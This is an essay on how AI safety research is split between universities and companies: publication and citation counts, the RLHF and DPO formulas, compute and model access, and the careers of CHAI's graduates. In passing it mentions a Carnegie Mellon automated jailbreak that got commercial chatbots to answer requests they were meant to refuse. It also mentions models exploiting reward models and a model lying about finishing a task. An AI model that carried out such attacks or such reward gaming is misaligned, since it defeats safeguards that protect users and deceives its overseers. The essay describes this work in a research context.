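Papers are a poor measure of what companies do. Professors need to publish to be promoted, while a company may have good reasons to keep a result to itself. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) point out in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* that publishing a safety method helps competitors if the method also makes a model more useful, and that details of a defence can help an attacker. Some researchers also don't get round to writing a paper. Strauss and colleagues found that Google DeepMind's published output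 on generative AI fell steeply between 2023 and 2024, and suggest that the company may be holding work back for competitive reasons.

### From 34 papers to 1,282

The founders of the field hoped that the main conferences would come to accept safety papers routinely, and this has happened. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) examined 69,290 papers accepted between 2020 and 2025 by ten leading conferences, including NeurIPS, ICML and the main meetings on language processing and AI ethics. In 2020 these conferences accepted 34 safety papers, or 0.5% of that year's papers. The number rose to 160 in 2023, 580 in 2024 and 1,282, or 6.4%, in 2025. That year safety overtook AI ethics, which had 1,213 papers.

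This count uses a narrow definition, close to the one used here. It includes papers about aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against misalignment, misuse, loss of control or catastrophe, and puts work on making ordinary machine learning more reliable in a separate class. One language model sorted the papers by title and abstract, and a related model then checked whether safety was a real aim of each paper or only a side note. On a sample, a model from another company made the same first-stage choices about which papers to keep in 98% of cases. The models' judgments matched less often on whether safety was a real aim, so the exact totals are uncertain, but such errors could not produce a 38-fold rise.

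Some of the growth may be relabelling. As safety became fashionable, a researcher who studied how to fool image classifiers in 2020 could study how to fool chatbots in 2025 and call it safety research. FLI had worried about this kind of opportunism in 2015, when there was little to gain from it. But researchers who change subject to follow fashion can still do real safety research, because an attack that gets a chatbot to explain how to make a weapon is a safety problem.

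Silva and Oduro do not separate university authors from company authors. Maganur and Kejriwal (2026), in *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration*, do, though for AI preprints in general. They could identify the authors' employers for about 28,000 papers from 2025. Of these, 65% had only university authors, 9% had only company authors and 26% had both. The proportions were almost the same in 2021, so universities did not lose ground by this measure during the years in which chatbots took off. ("University" here includes some government laboratories.)

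If safety papers follow the same pattern, universities produced about 830 of the 1,282 in 2025 on their own and contributed to about 340 more. The true figures may be somewhat lower, because companies focus more on safety. In the sample that Strauss and colleagues studied, about one in six of the companies' generative AI papers were about safety, compared with one in eight of the universities'. Even so, the difference would have to be very large to put universities in the minority.

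### Company papers are cited more

The ranking reverses when measured by citations, with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each having far more for their safety research than any of the six universities, according to Strauss and colleagues. The gap is similar across generative AI as a whole, where Google DeepMind has more citations than the four most-cited universities combined. OpenAI's papers average 278 citations each and Anthropic's 131, compared with 30 at the University of Washington, the highest average among the universities. Even after adjusting for subject, a company paper had about 4.5 times the odds of a university paper of being among the most-cited 1%.

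One reason is that a paper explaining how a company trained a popular model becomes the standard reference for people who use or study that model. OpenAI's 2022 paper on training language models to follow instructions, which had only OpenAI authors, has about 13,000 citations, more than all of MIT's generative AI papers in the sample combined. Strauss and colleagues note that their data omit these citations, so the companies' true lead is larger than they report. But many researchers who cite the paper want to make a model more useful and have no particular interest in safety.

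Citations also tend to go more to the paper that made an idea work on a large scale than to the earlier papers it drew on. In 2009, researchers at the University of Texas at Austin built TAMER, a system that learned from a person's feedback, eight years before OpenAI and DeepMind applied a similar idea to deep learning. Strauss and colleagues acknowledge that their totals don't account for originality. A company's fame and publicity also bring its papers more readers, and its larger models explain part of the difference.

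These biases make citations a poor guide to the quality of a typical university paper, but the gap is real. Thousands of researchers adopted reinforcement learning from human feedback because it worked. Companies developed most of the methods that shape how today's chatbots behave, and ten sound papers from a university group may affect those chatbots less than one company paper does.

### What counts as safety?

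The totals depend heavily on how safety research is defined. Strauss and colleagues include privacy, social bias, misinformation and the effects of AI products on their users, as well as alignment and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model). Delaney and colleagues counted only technical work on building AI systems that are unlikely to cause large-scale harm through misuse or accident. They found 80 papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024, or fewer than three a month. They covered a shorter period and fewer companies, but their narrower definition must explain much of the difference from 383.

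People disagreed about which research to include before these counts were made. In 2020 Gavin Leech, then a PhD student, argued in *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* that people in effective altruism were overlooking most of the relevant research. Estimates of the field's size typically included only people who said they worked on the risks of very advanced AI. Leech thought some ordinary computer science, such as making systems robust or transparent, would help with those risks too. Even a small share of relevant work would matter, since universities had perhaps 84,000 to 103,000 computer scientists working on AI.

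He estimated the relevant share of academic AI research as

(C × CS × SL) + (S × SL)

where

- C is the share of research that aims to make AI more capable
- CS is the part of that research which also helps to make present systems safe
- S is the share that aims directly at making present systems safe
- SL is the part of all this short-term safety work that also helps with very advanced AI.

Suppose, for illustration, that C is 80%, CS is 5%, S is 2% and SL is 10%. The relevant share is then 0.8 × 0.05 × 0.1 + 0.02 × 0.1, or 0.6%, which in a field of 90,000 people equals 540 full-time researchers. Leech assumed that such work was 80% less effective than work aimed squarely at advanced AI, which reduces the figure to 108. The dedicated field was about the same size at the time, since a well-known annual review had covered about 110 researchers in 2019. Leech excluded centres such as CHAI and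 FHI from the academic count because he had already counted them in the dedicated field.

The estimate of 108 researchers depends heavily on what share of short-term safety work helps with advanced AI, which nobody knows how to measure. If the share is only 1%, the estimate falls to 11. Leech said he was highly confident that academia's contribution was notable but had low confidence in any particular estimate.

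His critics thought the discount was too small. Buck Shlegeris, who later ran the safety organisation Redwood Research, replied that alignment probably needs focused attention and that people with other goals would rarely solve its central problems. He guessed that dedicated researchers did about 70% of the valuable work. With the invented numbers above, that would imply adjacent research was about 91% less effective per person, rather than 80%. Another reader pointed out that thousands of academics study animals, yet nobody concludes that animal welfare gets plenty of attention.

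Leech's examples supported both sides. He listed nine useful academic contributions, including inverse reinforcement learning and Marcus Hutter's mathematical theory of intelligent agents. Shlegeris noted that these covered two decades, and that Leech himself rated two pieces of dedicated work from 2019 alone as more important. Inverse reinforcement learning shows why the dispute is hard to settle. It dates from 2000, long before AI safety was an academic field, so ordinary research can produce useful ideas. But Russell's group had to change the method considerably before it was much use for controlling a machine.

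Leech's generous accounting has become less necessary as the number of conference papers has grown. Universities now publish hundreds of papers a year explicitly about the safety of capable systems, but the critics' question still applies to the content of those papers. Of the 2,182 safety papers that Silva and Oduro identified, 72% are about interpretability, attacks that test a model's safeguards, or training models to behave as intended. Only 28 papers are mainly about deceptive models, tests for dangerous abilities, biological weapons, or "control", meaning ways to use a model safely even if its goals are bad.

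The figure of 28 makes the gap look worse than it is. Each paper is counted only under its main topic, and much of the interpretability research is meant to help detect deception. Tests for dangerous abilities often appear in reports that nobody submits to a conference. Companies had not published much on these subjects either. Among company papers up to July 2024, Delaney and colleagues found none on control, one that deliberately created a misbehaving model to study, and none on the risks of AI systems interacting with one another. They expected companies to have little incentive to start publishing on those interactions. A university group such as Vincent Conitzer's at Carnegie Mellon has less competition on that subject.

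Silva and Oduro object to the narrow definition for the opposite reason. They tested whether safety research deals with harm to Black people, and found that none of the 2,182 safety papers named Black communities in its abstract. Only 11% mentioned any harm that AI causes to people or social groups, compared with 78% of ethics papers. They argue that the field treats an imagined catastrophe as a safety problem and racial harm happening now as mere "bias". Strauss and colleagues similarly criticise companies for neglecting what happens after a product is released, and found 53 university papers on misinformation but only eight from companies.

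Silva and Oduro acknowledge that part of the first result follows from their definitions, because they told the model to put most studies of social bias under ethics. They therefore also checked researchers' wording. Only three of 254 papers about race described the harm in the language of safety, so researchers themselves seem to make the same distinction. Separating the two subjects is reasonable for measuring whether the 2015 programme succeeded, since FLI's donors were chiefly worried about losing control of powerful systems. A broader definition would put universities even further ahead. Adding the ethics papers would nearly double the 2025 total, to 2,495, and Strauss and colleagues found that research on bias comes almost entirely from universities.

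### People and money

There is no good count of academic safety researchers. The best-known estimate for 2025, repeated in EA Crux Project's *Safety Research & Resources*, is about 600 full-time technical researchers at 68 organisations, plus about 500 people in governance and policy. But it covers organisations that explicitly call themselves AI safety groups, so it leaves out the typical professor's lab. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours includes companies and universities in its estimate of several thousand people working on major AI risks.

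The conference papers allow a rough check. A machine learning PhD student might lead one or two papers a year at this level. If universities alone produced about 830 safety papers in 2025, those papers were the main work of some 400 to 800 students, not counting supervisors and other co-authors. Olson found 373 safety staff at four companies. The two numbers are not strictly comparable, because hers leaves out Microsoft, Meta and the Chinese developers, while the papers come from all over the world. But they suggest that universities have at least as many people working on safety as the leading companies.

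Measured by money, the companies are far ahead. They don't publish their safety budgets, but at $300,000 per person, which is low for a leading AI company, 373 people would cost about $112 million a year, excluding compute. That is around 50 times the average annual gifts to CHAI and would pay for about 1,100 American PhD students. Universities can therefore have as many researchers as the companies on a much smaller budget, but most of the university researchers are still in training and leave after five or six years.

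The 830 university papers also come from hundreds of labs, each with one professor and a handful of students who need separate results for their own theses. OpenAI's 200 people, by contrast, share an employer, a computing system and the same models, and managers can move 20 of them onto an urgent problem.

### China's university groups

In China, universities have a larger share of the leading safety groups. Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that promotes AI safety, named 11 key research groups, mainly at universities, in its report *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024). The report also counted nearly 15 technical papers a month on the safety of frontier models over the previous six months.

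Concordia AI published a new edition on 14 July 2026. EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) reports that Concordia counted 57 papers in April 2026, up from about 36 in June 2025, and 28 key groups, 20 of them at universities. Shanghai AI Lab, a government-backed research institute, had co-authored about one paper in ten. The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China* describes a Concordia AI database in which Chinese output rises from a couple of papers a month in 2023 to between 50 and 60 by mid-2026.

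China has few of the independent non-profits that employ many safety researchers in Britain and the United States. In an essay for the newsletter ChinaTalk, summarised by EconoTimes, Nick Corvino argues that limited philanthropy and the rules for charities push researchers towards established institutions. A foreign foundation must either register an office in China or send its money through a Chinese partner's bank account. A student who wants to study AI safety therefore has little choice but to do so at a university or a state-backed institute.

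China has companies with very capable models, but most of its leading safety groups are still at universities. This counts against the idea that safety research naturally moves into companies as models become more capable. However, the universities' large share may be due more to how little safety research Chinese companies have published than to how much the universities do. Companies could start publishing more. In October 2026, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* newsletter covered a new safety department at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok.

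### What stayed small

Safety is still a small part of AI research at both companies and universities. It was the subject of 6.4% of papers at the leading conferences in 2025, and 3.4% of staff at the four companies in Olson's count worked on it. These percentages measure different things, but neither is evidence that universities have neglected safety more than companies have.

Academic safety research stayed small in the size of its groups and in its influence on frontier models. Even CHAI, the best-funded technical centre at a university, has far fewer researchers than OpenAI has safety staff, and most other university groups are a single professor's lab. Together, university groups publish more than the companies do, but the companies' papers get far more citations, and the companies decide which safety methods go into the models people use.

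## Did the shift to very large models leave university labs behind?

A common explanation for the companies' lead is the size of their models. On this view, safety research came to mean experiments on frontier models (the most capable of their time), which universities could neither train nor look inside. According to the publication Transformer, training one in 2025 took more than 100,000 GPUs (the chips that do most AI computing), hundreds of millions of dollars and a team of expensive engineers. Adam Gleave, who founded the non-profit FAR.AI, told Transformer that academic computer science "is not structured to support that". David Krueger said many researchers feel they have to work in industry to study the best models.

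The shift to very large models is a better explanation for the 2020s than for the 2010s. Less than a decade ago, a few GPUs were enough to train a language model. The method that later made chatbots usable began in 2017 as an experiment that almost any university lab could have afforded.

### Learning from comparisons

Some tasks are easy to recognise and hard to specify. Nobody knows how to write a numerical reward for a good backflip, but anyone can say which of two attempts looks better. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used such judgments to train simulated robots and programs that play Atari video games. This was the joint OpenAI–DeepMind work on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which has three steps:

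1. The system acts, and a person watches two clips of its behaviour, each a second or two long, and picks the better one.
2. A separate neural network, the reward model, learns to score clips in a way that predicts people's choices.
3. The system learns by ordinary reinforcement learning to behave in ways that the reward model scores highly.

The steps run side by side, so people keep judging new behaviour as the system changes. To connect scores with choices, the researchers used a formula that resembles the rating system in chess. If the reward model gives two options the scores r(A) and r(B), the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

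exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

Suppose A scores 1 and B scores 0. The formula predicts that people will choose A 2.72 / (2.72 + 1), or 73%, of the time. If people choose A more often than that, training widens the gap between the scores, and if they choose it less often, training narrows the gap. Only the difference matters, so scores of 11 and 10 would give the same prediction.

A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour. But when the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start of training, the reward model sometimes captured only part of what people wanted, and a program playing Pong learned to avoid losing points but not to win any. It kept up the same rally endlessly.

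Training on one Atari game took about a day on a single rented GPU. Christiano and colleagues put the cost at about $25 for compute and $36 for five hours of comparisons at the American minimum wage. A hundred runs would have cost $2,500 in compute, much less than even a small FLI grant. They also described their method as a special case of Berkeley's assistance games where the person can only state preferences. Universities therefore had the ideas and could afford the equipment. But few of FLI's 2015 grants had gone to deep learning, so the new university programmes had few people ready to take up the method.

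### From Atari games to ChatGPT

The cost rose when OpenAI applied the method to GPT-3, its 2020 language model with 175 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns). GPT-3 had learned to predict the next word of text from the internet, so it often continued a request instead of carrying it out. When asked in French for a story about a frog that travels to ancient Greece, it listed more story ideas. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) set out to correct this in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*.

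The researchers hired about 40 contractors, chosen with a screening test. The contractors wrote examples of good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. For 33,000 prompts, the contractors also ranked between four and nine of the model's answers from best to worst, and the researchers trained a reward model on these rankings. This was an efficient way to collect data, because a ranking of nine answers yields 36 comparisons. Finally, the researchers trained GPT-3 to write answers that the reward model scored highly.

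The last step needs a safeguard, because a reward model makes mistakes and a language model can learn to exploit them. Ouyang and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty for drifting away from the model that had imitated the contractors. For each answer, the training aims for a high value of

r(answer) − β × log(new probability of the answer / old probability of the answer)

where β sets the size of the penalty. Suppose the old model gives answer A 20% of the time and answer B 80% of the time, and the scores are again 1 and 0. The best new probabilities are proportional to the old ones multiplied by exp(score/β). If β is 0.5, A gets 0.2 × 7.39 = 1.48 and B gets 0.8 × 1 = 0.8, so the new model gives answer A 65% of the time. If β is 1, the penalty is stronger and the figure is only 40%.

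The contractors preferred the resulting model, InstructGPT, to the original GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons. They also preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters to the full GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, trained in a similar way, and RLHF soon became standard across the industry.

Fine-tuning GPT-3 with RLHF took less than 2% as much compute as originally training the model. On a machine with eight A100s, a type of GPU common in universities, RLHF would have taken about 24 days at the chips' full theoretical speed, compared with four years for the original training. In practice both would have been much slower, and GPT-3's parameters alone would have filled more than half of the machine's memory, leaving too little room for training. Alignment took little extra compute for a company that already had the model, but OpenAI did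 not let outsiders download GPT-3.

University labs were short of people as well as compute. A well-equipped lab could have trained a model about as large as the small InstructGPT, but it would have had trouble finding enough people for the rest of the work. The InstructGPT paper has 20 authors, who had to manage contractors, write their instructions and keep a complicated training process stable. Few professors could organise this work with a handful of students.

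OpenAI also had customers, who supplied most of its training prompts. About 57% of their requests were for open-ended writing or brainstorming, and only about 18% were for classifying text or answering questions, the main focus of public research datasets. The contractors preferred InstructGPT to a version of GPT-3 trained on one of these datasets 78% of the time. A university lab that relied on public data would have been training its model mainly for tasks that made up a minority of these customers' requests.

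### A thousand to one

University labs now have far less compute than industry. *Expanding Academia's Role in Public Sector AI* (Klyman, Bao and colleagues, 2024), a Stanford policy brief, concluded that no university in the world could build a frontier system on a par with industry's. The same week that Princeton announced a purchase of 300 H100s, then the best GPUs available, Meta announced that it would buy 350,000. Harvard had bought 384 the year before.

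Individual researchers have far fewer GPUs. In April 2024 Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *$100K or 100 Days*, surveyed 50 academics at 35 institutions about the hardware available for a single project. They could typically use four GPUs for a few days at a time, and 85% had no budget for renting more from a cloud provider. By the researchers' measurements, four A100 GPUs could train a language model with 1 billion parameters in 18 days, and eight would need 77 days to train one with 6.9 billion. These results were better than many academics had assumed, but the models were small compared with Kimi K3.1 Pro, a leading Chinese model released in October 2026, which has 3 trillion parameters according to Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*.

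The gap is also growing. *Survey of HPC in US Research Institutions* (2025), which covered more than 50 leading American institutions, found that university computing capacity grew about 18% a year, compared with 78% in industry. At those rates, industry's advantage grows by half each year and almost eightfold in five years.

Surveys nevertheless suggest that compute was not the main constraint for most researchers, at least until 2022. For *Resource Democratization* (2024), Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues surveyed more than 500 American AI researchers, mainly in June 2022. Of these, 90% said that specialised knowledge or talent had been very important to the success of their most significant recent project, while 52% said the same of large amounts of compute. If their budget doubled, about half would first hire people and only a fifth would first buy compute. Academics and company researchers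 reported using similar numbers of GPU-hours on their most demanding projects, though the companies' GPUs may have been faster.

*Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research* (2023), a survey of 312 language researchers, likewise found no evidence that those in industry had significantly more compute. But compute was very unevenly spread, with 88% of the respondents sharing less than 10% of the GPUs. The main divide was between a few well-equipped teams and everyone else, including many company employees. Transformer also reports that some employees of AI companies have little more access to the best models than academics do.

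These surveys are weak evidence about safety research today. They covered AI or language research in general, and Gelles and colleagues collected their answers before ChatGPT came out. They also found that the heaviest users of compute worried most about not having enough, and a lab studying very large models will be a heavy user. Still, the results suggest that a shortage of GPUs was not the main reason so few academics worked on safety in the field's early years.

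Governments have begun to help. In January 2024 the National Science Foundation (NSF) started a pilot of the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which gives American researchers access to computing, data and models. By September 2026 the pilot had supported more than 800 projects, with help from more than 25 private partners, MeriTalk reports. That month NSF announced a permanent operations centre led by the San Diego Supercomputer Center. It had offered up to $35 million over up to five years to run the scheme, but not to fund research or new hardware, according to GrantExec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*. Proposals for the full resource had called for $2.25 billion.

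NSF is also spending $100 million on regional computing hubs, starting with ten, as Bennet (2026) reports in *NSF Launches $100M Program to Expand Regional AI Research Infrastructure*. The full amount would not pay for one frontier model, and safety researchers have to share it with every other field that uses AI.

Germany's JUPITER, one of the largest public supercomputers, has about 23,500 advanced Nvidia chips, according to Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026). The index estimates that one of Tesla's private clusters is equivalent to about 66,000 H100s. It also lists DeltaAI, an Illinois machine that serves American researchers, with 608 chips of the same type as JUPITER's. That is plenty for studying models of moderate size, but each project gets only a share of it.

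### What outsiders can study

Most safety experiments do not require anyone to train a frontier model. They require access to one, and companies offer several kinds.

| Access | What an outsider can do | What remains out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Paid interface | Send requests and study the answers | The model's internal workings |
| Fine-tuning through the company | Train the model further on chosen examples and see how it changes | Its internal workings, and any training the company forbids |
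| Weights | Run the model, examine and alter its internal workings, and retrain it | How it came to behave as it does |
| Weights, training data and copies saved during training | Trace a behaviour to particular data or a stage of training | The largest models, whose developers rarely release all this |

Almost any lab can afford to use a leading model through a paid interface. In October 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro cost $2 per million tokens (short pieces of text) sent to the model and $10 per million tokens it produced, according to Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol cost the same, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 cost twice as much. At these prices, a student could ask a model 10,000 questions to measure how often it flatters its users or gives dangerous advice. If each question and each answer were a thousand tokens long, the test would cost about $120 on the first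 two models and $240 on Claude, which is less than the price of a conference ticket.

The disadvantage is that the company can change or withdraw a model, and then nobody can repeat the experiment. *Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024), the report of an NSF workshop, describes a common solution, which is to start with a commercial model and then reproduce the work on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download.

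### Important work on small models

Some of the most influential recent work on alignment came from a university and used only modest models. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed how to train a language model on human preferences without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. All six authors were at Stanford, including the FLI grantee Stefano Ermon.

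Their method depends on reversing the calculation in RLHF. In the earlier example, with β at 0.5, training raised the probability of answer A from 20% to 65% and lowered that of B from 80% to 35%. Someone who knew only those probabilities could work out the difference between the two scores:

0.5 × [log(0.65/0.20) − log(0.35/0.80)] = 1

A language model's probabilities, compared with those of the model it started from, therefore already contain an implied score for each answer. There is no need to train a second network to produce one. Direct preference optimisation puts the implied scores into the formula for people's choices and adjusts the language model until it predicts those choices well. When a person has preferred A to B, training reduces

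−log σ(β log[new probability of A / old probability of A] − β log[new probability of B / old probability of B])

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) turns a difference in scores into a probability. At the start, the new and old probabilities are equal, so the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 50%. Training makes A more likely relative to B, and it makes the largest adjustments where the implied scores are most wrong.

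On summarising and simple dialogue, the method matched or beat the standard form of RLHF and was much easier to run. The largest model tested had 6 billion parameters. The method spread quickly, and Meta used it to train its Llama 3 models. By March 2025 there were enough variations for a long review, *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025).

This is strong evidence that universities could still contribute to aligning large models. A shortage of compute may even have given academics a reason to look for a simpler method. But Rafailov and colleagues built on language models and public collections of human comparisons that others had already paid for, so they did not have to hire 40 contractors.

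University researchers have also found weaknesses in models whose weights they could not access. In 2023 a team mainly from Carnegie Mellon developed an automated attack that got open-weight chatbots to answer requests they were supposed to refuse. One of the team then tried it on ChatGPT, and to their surprise it worked. It also worked on Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Researchers Discover New Vulnerability in Large Language Models*. "We didn't set out to attack proprietary large language models", said Matt Fredrikson, a professor on the team. As with CHAI's attack on Go programs, a small group had found a serious fault that the developers had missed.

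Interpretability depends more on access to the weights. Researchers record the numbers inside a model as it processes a sentence, change some of them and see how the output changes. They can't do this through a paid interface, but a student with one GPU can run the kinds of experiment on an open-weight model that only Anthropic's staff can run on Claude. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, told Transformer that safety had become a "super, super hot topic" in computer science departments and that universities had no shortage of interested students.

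It is less clear how well results from small models apply to large ones. Carnegie Mellon's attack also worked on large models, but researchers cannot use a small model to study how a much more capable one plans a long task or hides what it is doing if the small model can do neither. Academics therefore need open-weight models close to the frontier.

### Three months behind and too large to run

The best open-weight models are now very close to the best closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) took each leading open-weight model's score on an index of many tests and found when a publicly available closed model first reached it. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177.

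Other measures give longer delays. The research group Epoch AI found an average delay of four months since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, put the delay at four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see in advance. Open-weight models may therefore score better on well-known tests than their general ability would justify. Raschka also points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they did not release.

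Ten months is a short time for a university. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety non-profit Apollo Research, told Transformer that publishing at even the fastest conferences takes about three months. A student who began a year-long project on the best closed model would be writing about an old model by the end. The delay matters more for researchers who want to warn the public about a new model's behaviour before millions of people use it.

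Size is a greater obstacle. Even compressed to four bits per parameter, Kimi K3.1 Pro takes up 1,500 gigabytes, while a machine with eight 80-gigabyte A100s has 640 gigabytes of GPU memory. A lab would need three of these machines just to load the model. Each cost nearly $200,000 in 2024, so three would have cost about as much as a whole American doctorate. Retraining the model takes several times more memory. Newer GPUs hold more. A lab can also pay an outside company to run the model, but it may then lose the access to the internal workings that made the open weights useful.

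Open-weight models have therefore removed much of the need for a developer's permission, but only part of the difficulty of getting enough compute. Most academics will study smaller open-weight models, which are further behind the frontier than Kimi. A few well-funded groups can study the largest ones, as can projects that win time on a public supercomputer.

### What only the companies can study

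Outside researchers find it hardest to study how a frontier model came to behave as it does. If a model lies about having finished a task, the cause might be the text it first learned from, the human feedback or a later stage of reinforcement learning. To find out, a researcher would ideally repeat the training with one thing changed, but universities can do this only with small models.

The same difficulty affects AI research in general. Khandelwal and colleagues cite CLIP, an OpenAI model that connects images with text. Researchers at first attributed much of its success to one part of its training method, and controlled experiments took about three years to show that this part mattered less than they had thought. Universities are well suited to such slow, careful work, but few labs can afford it. A similar mistake about why a safety method works could last just as long.

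Outsiders also cannot study models that a company uses internally before release, or see how people use a chatbot in millions of private conversations. They cannot properly examine the monitoring systems around a closed model either, because they see only whether a request succeeds. Company researchers can study all of this, but their employers may not let them publish what they find. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff combed through research papers for unflattering implications, and that this affected which projects people were willing to start.

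### Could theory have stayed central?

The work CHAI was known for in 2016 needed almost no compute, so the price of GPUs cannot explain why it lost its central place. Some professors went on proving theorems about assistance games throughout the 2020s. But a theorem about an ideal machine that reasons correctly about a person's preferences gave engineers little help with a neural network whose reasoning nobody understood. Ouyang and colleagues called earlier alignment research "rather abstract", and they could show that their own method improved a product people were using.

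They acknowledged that improving existing models did not directly address the problems that arise only with systems more capable than people. RLHF works only if people can judge the answers, and Christiano had already recognised in his FLI project that some tasks are too complex for people to judge. People also disagree with one another. The contractors who trained InstructGPT agreed only about 73% of the time, and the reward model had to combine their judgments into a single score.

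Theory could therefore have remained important, but probably only alongside experiments on language models. Direct preference optimisation is the best example of this combination. Its central step is a few lines of algebra that a student could check by hand, but engineers had little reason to adopt the method until the Stanford team showed that it worked on models with billions of parameters.

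## Why did people who cared about safety leave universities or never enter them?

CHAI's early research needed hardly any compute, yet most of its students have since left universities. Of the 16 PhD students whose later jobs CHAI lists on its staff page, eight went to companies, five went to non-profits and three became professors.

### Where CHAI's students went

| Finished | Professor | Company | Non-profit |
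|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Dorsa Sadigh (Stanford) | – | – |
| 2018 | Jaime Fernández Fisac (Princeton, after Waymo) | – | – |
| 2020 | Dylan Hadfield-Menell (MIT) | Rohin Shah (Google DeepMind) | – |
| 2021 | – | Thanard Kurutach (Cruise), Thomas Krendl Gilbert (Hortus AI) | Vael Gates (FAR.AI) |
| 2022 | – | Smitha Milli (Meta) | Dan Hendrycks (Center for AI Safety) |
| 2023 | – | Michael Dennis (Google DeepMind) | Adam Gleave (FAR.AI) |
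| 2024 | – | Olivia Watkins and Sam Toyer (OpenAI) | – |
| Unclear | – | Scott Emmons (Google DeepMind) | Lawrence Chan (METR), Daniel Filan (MATS) |

The table has gaps. CHAI does not date the page, and parts of it are old. For example, Kurutach's employer, a self-driving car company, lost its owner's funding for robotaxis in 2024. Several students whom CHAI lists as current started in 2019 or 2020 and may have finished. Chan joined METR, which tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, while he was still working on his doctorate. Some of the company jobs have little to do with AI safety as defined here. Milli, for instance, studies how social media rankings affect people.

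The three professors were among the first four students to finish, and all three had started their doctorates before CHAI opened. Nobody who finished later has become a professor, as far as the page shows. Some still may, because new PhDs often spend several years as postdocs first, but Gilbert, Gates and Milli all did postdocs and then left universities. According to CHAI's progress report, two of the four students who finished in the year to April 2023 stayed in universities. Neither is a professor yet, unless CHAI has left someone out.

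CHAI's postdocs were more likely to stay in academia. Karthika Mohan became an assistant professor at Oregon State University, and Erdem Bıyık took a similar post at the University of Southern California. CHAI announced Mohan's appointment along with Hadfield-Menell's move to MIT.

CHAI's influence on companies is easier to see. Shah is head of AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind, according to Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him for a podcast. One of Shah's three doctoral supervisors, according to CHAI, was Anca Dragan, who also leads safety work at DeepMind. Both went to the same company, although the founders of the field had expected professors' students to become the next professors.

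Shah's account of his job at Google suggests one reason to choose industry over a university. He told Wiblin that Google has to produce a single set of model weights that meets perhaps a hundred requirements, and that a change meant to improve safety can unexpectedly interfere with other requirements. A researcher working on one problem at a time in a university lab would rarely discover this.

### Professors on leave

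Dragan's biography on the conference site Underline describes her as an associate professor at Berkeley, on leave to head AI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind. She was still at Google in October 2026, when *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) set out the company's approach to safety for its new model. The summary of her 2025 talk, *What to optimize for*, traces a path from robot arms to Gemini. She had thought since graduate school that deciding what a machine should optimise was a deeper and harder question than how to optimise it. CHAI started from the same idea, and she now works on that question with one of the most capable models in the world.

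Sam Bowman is similarly on long-term leave from New York University (NYU) and works on technical safety at Anthropic. He leads a group there that works on alignment and on the welfare of AI systems, according to MATS's *Sam Bowman*. He gives 2022–24 as the years when he led NYU's Alignment Research Group, but NYU (2026) still named him as one of the group's leaders in July 2026, when it announced a $25,000 gift from Microsoft. The gift would pay for about three months of a PhD student's time at the prices described earlier.

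A university is better off when a professor takes leave instead of resigning, because the professor may come back. Pieter Abbeel, one of CHAI's founding professors, worked at OpenAI in 2016–17, during CHAI's first year, and kept his position at Berkeley. But a department usually cannot replace a professor who is on leave, and new students have to find another supervisor. Leave also makes the academic field look larger than it is, because staff pages still list people who work elsewhere.

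Companies have begun to recruit well beyond computer science. In July 2026, Jacob Tsimerman, a number theorist at the University of Toronto, won the most prestigious award in mathematics and announced minutes later that he was joining OpenAI's safety division. *Why tech companies are poaching top economists* (Tiku, 2026) reports that Google and Anthropic had hired three leading economics professors since May to study AI's effect on jobs.

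### Do safety researchers leave more often?

AI researchers in general leave universities in large numbers. About 70% of people with a PhD in AI take jobs in industry, up from 20% two decades earlier, according to research by Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson described in Eastwood's *Study: Industry now dominates AI research*. They also found that the number of academic research posts had stayed roughly flat since 2006, while industry hiring rose eightfold.

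If the number of faculty posts stayed flat, most PhD graduates would be pushed out of academia even if companies paid badly. A professor who trains ten PhD students over a career needs only one successor, so the other nine must find other work. The same is true in history and physics, but AI researchers have far more attractive alternatives.

Half of the 16 CHAI students in the table went to companies, compared with 70% for AI as a whole. Thirteen (81%) left universities, if going to a non-profit counts as leaving. Suppose 30% of all AI graduates stayed in universities, which is probably too high because some of those outside industry work for governments. A typical group of 16 would then include about five who stayed, and by chance alone it would include three or fewer about a quarter of the time. Berkeley is also only 13 miles from San Francisco, where several AI companies have offices,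 so its students may be unusually likely to take jobs there.

These figures give little reason to think that safety researchers leave universities more often than other AI researchers, but they do seem to go to different places. Safety researchers can find jobs at a group of independent non-profits, an option that most people who finish a doctorate in computer vision don't have.

### What companies pay

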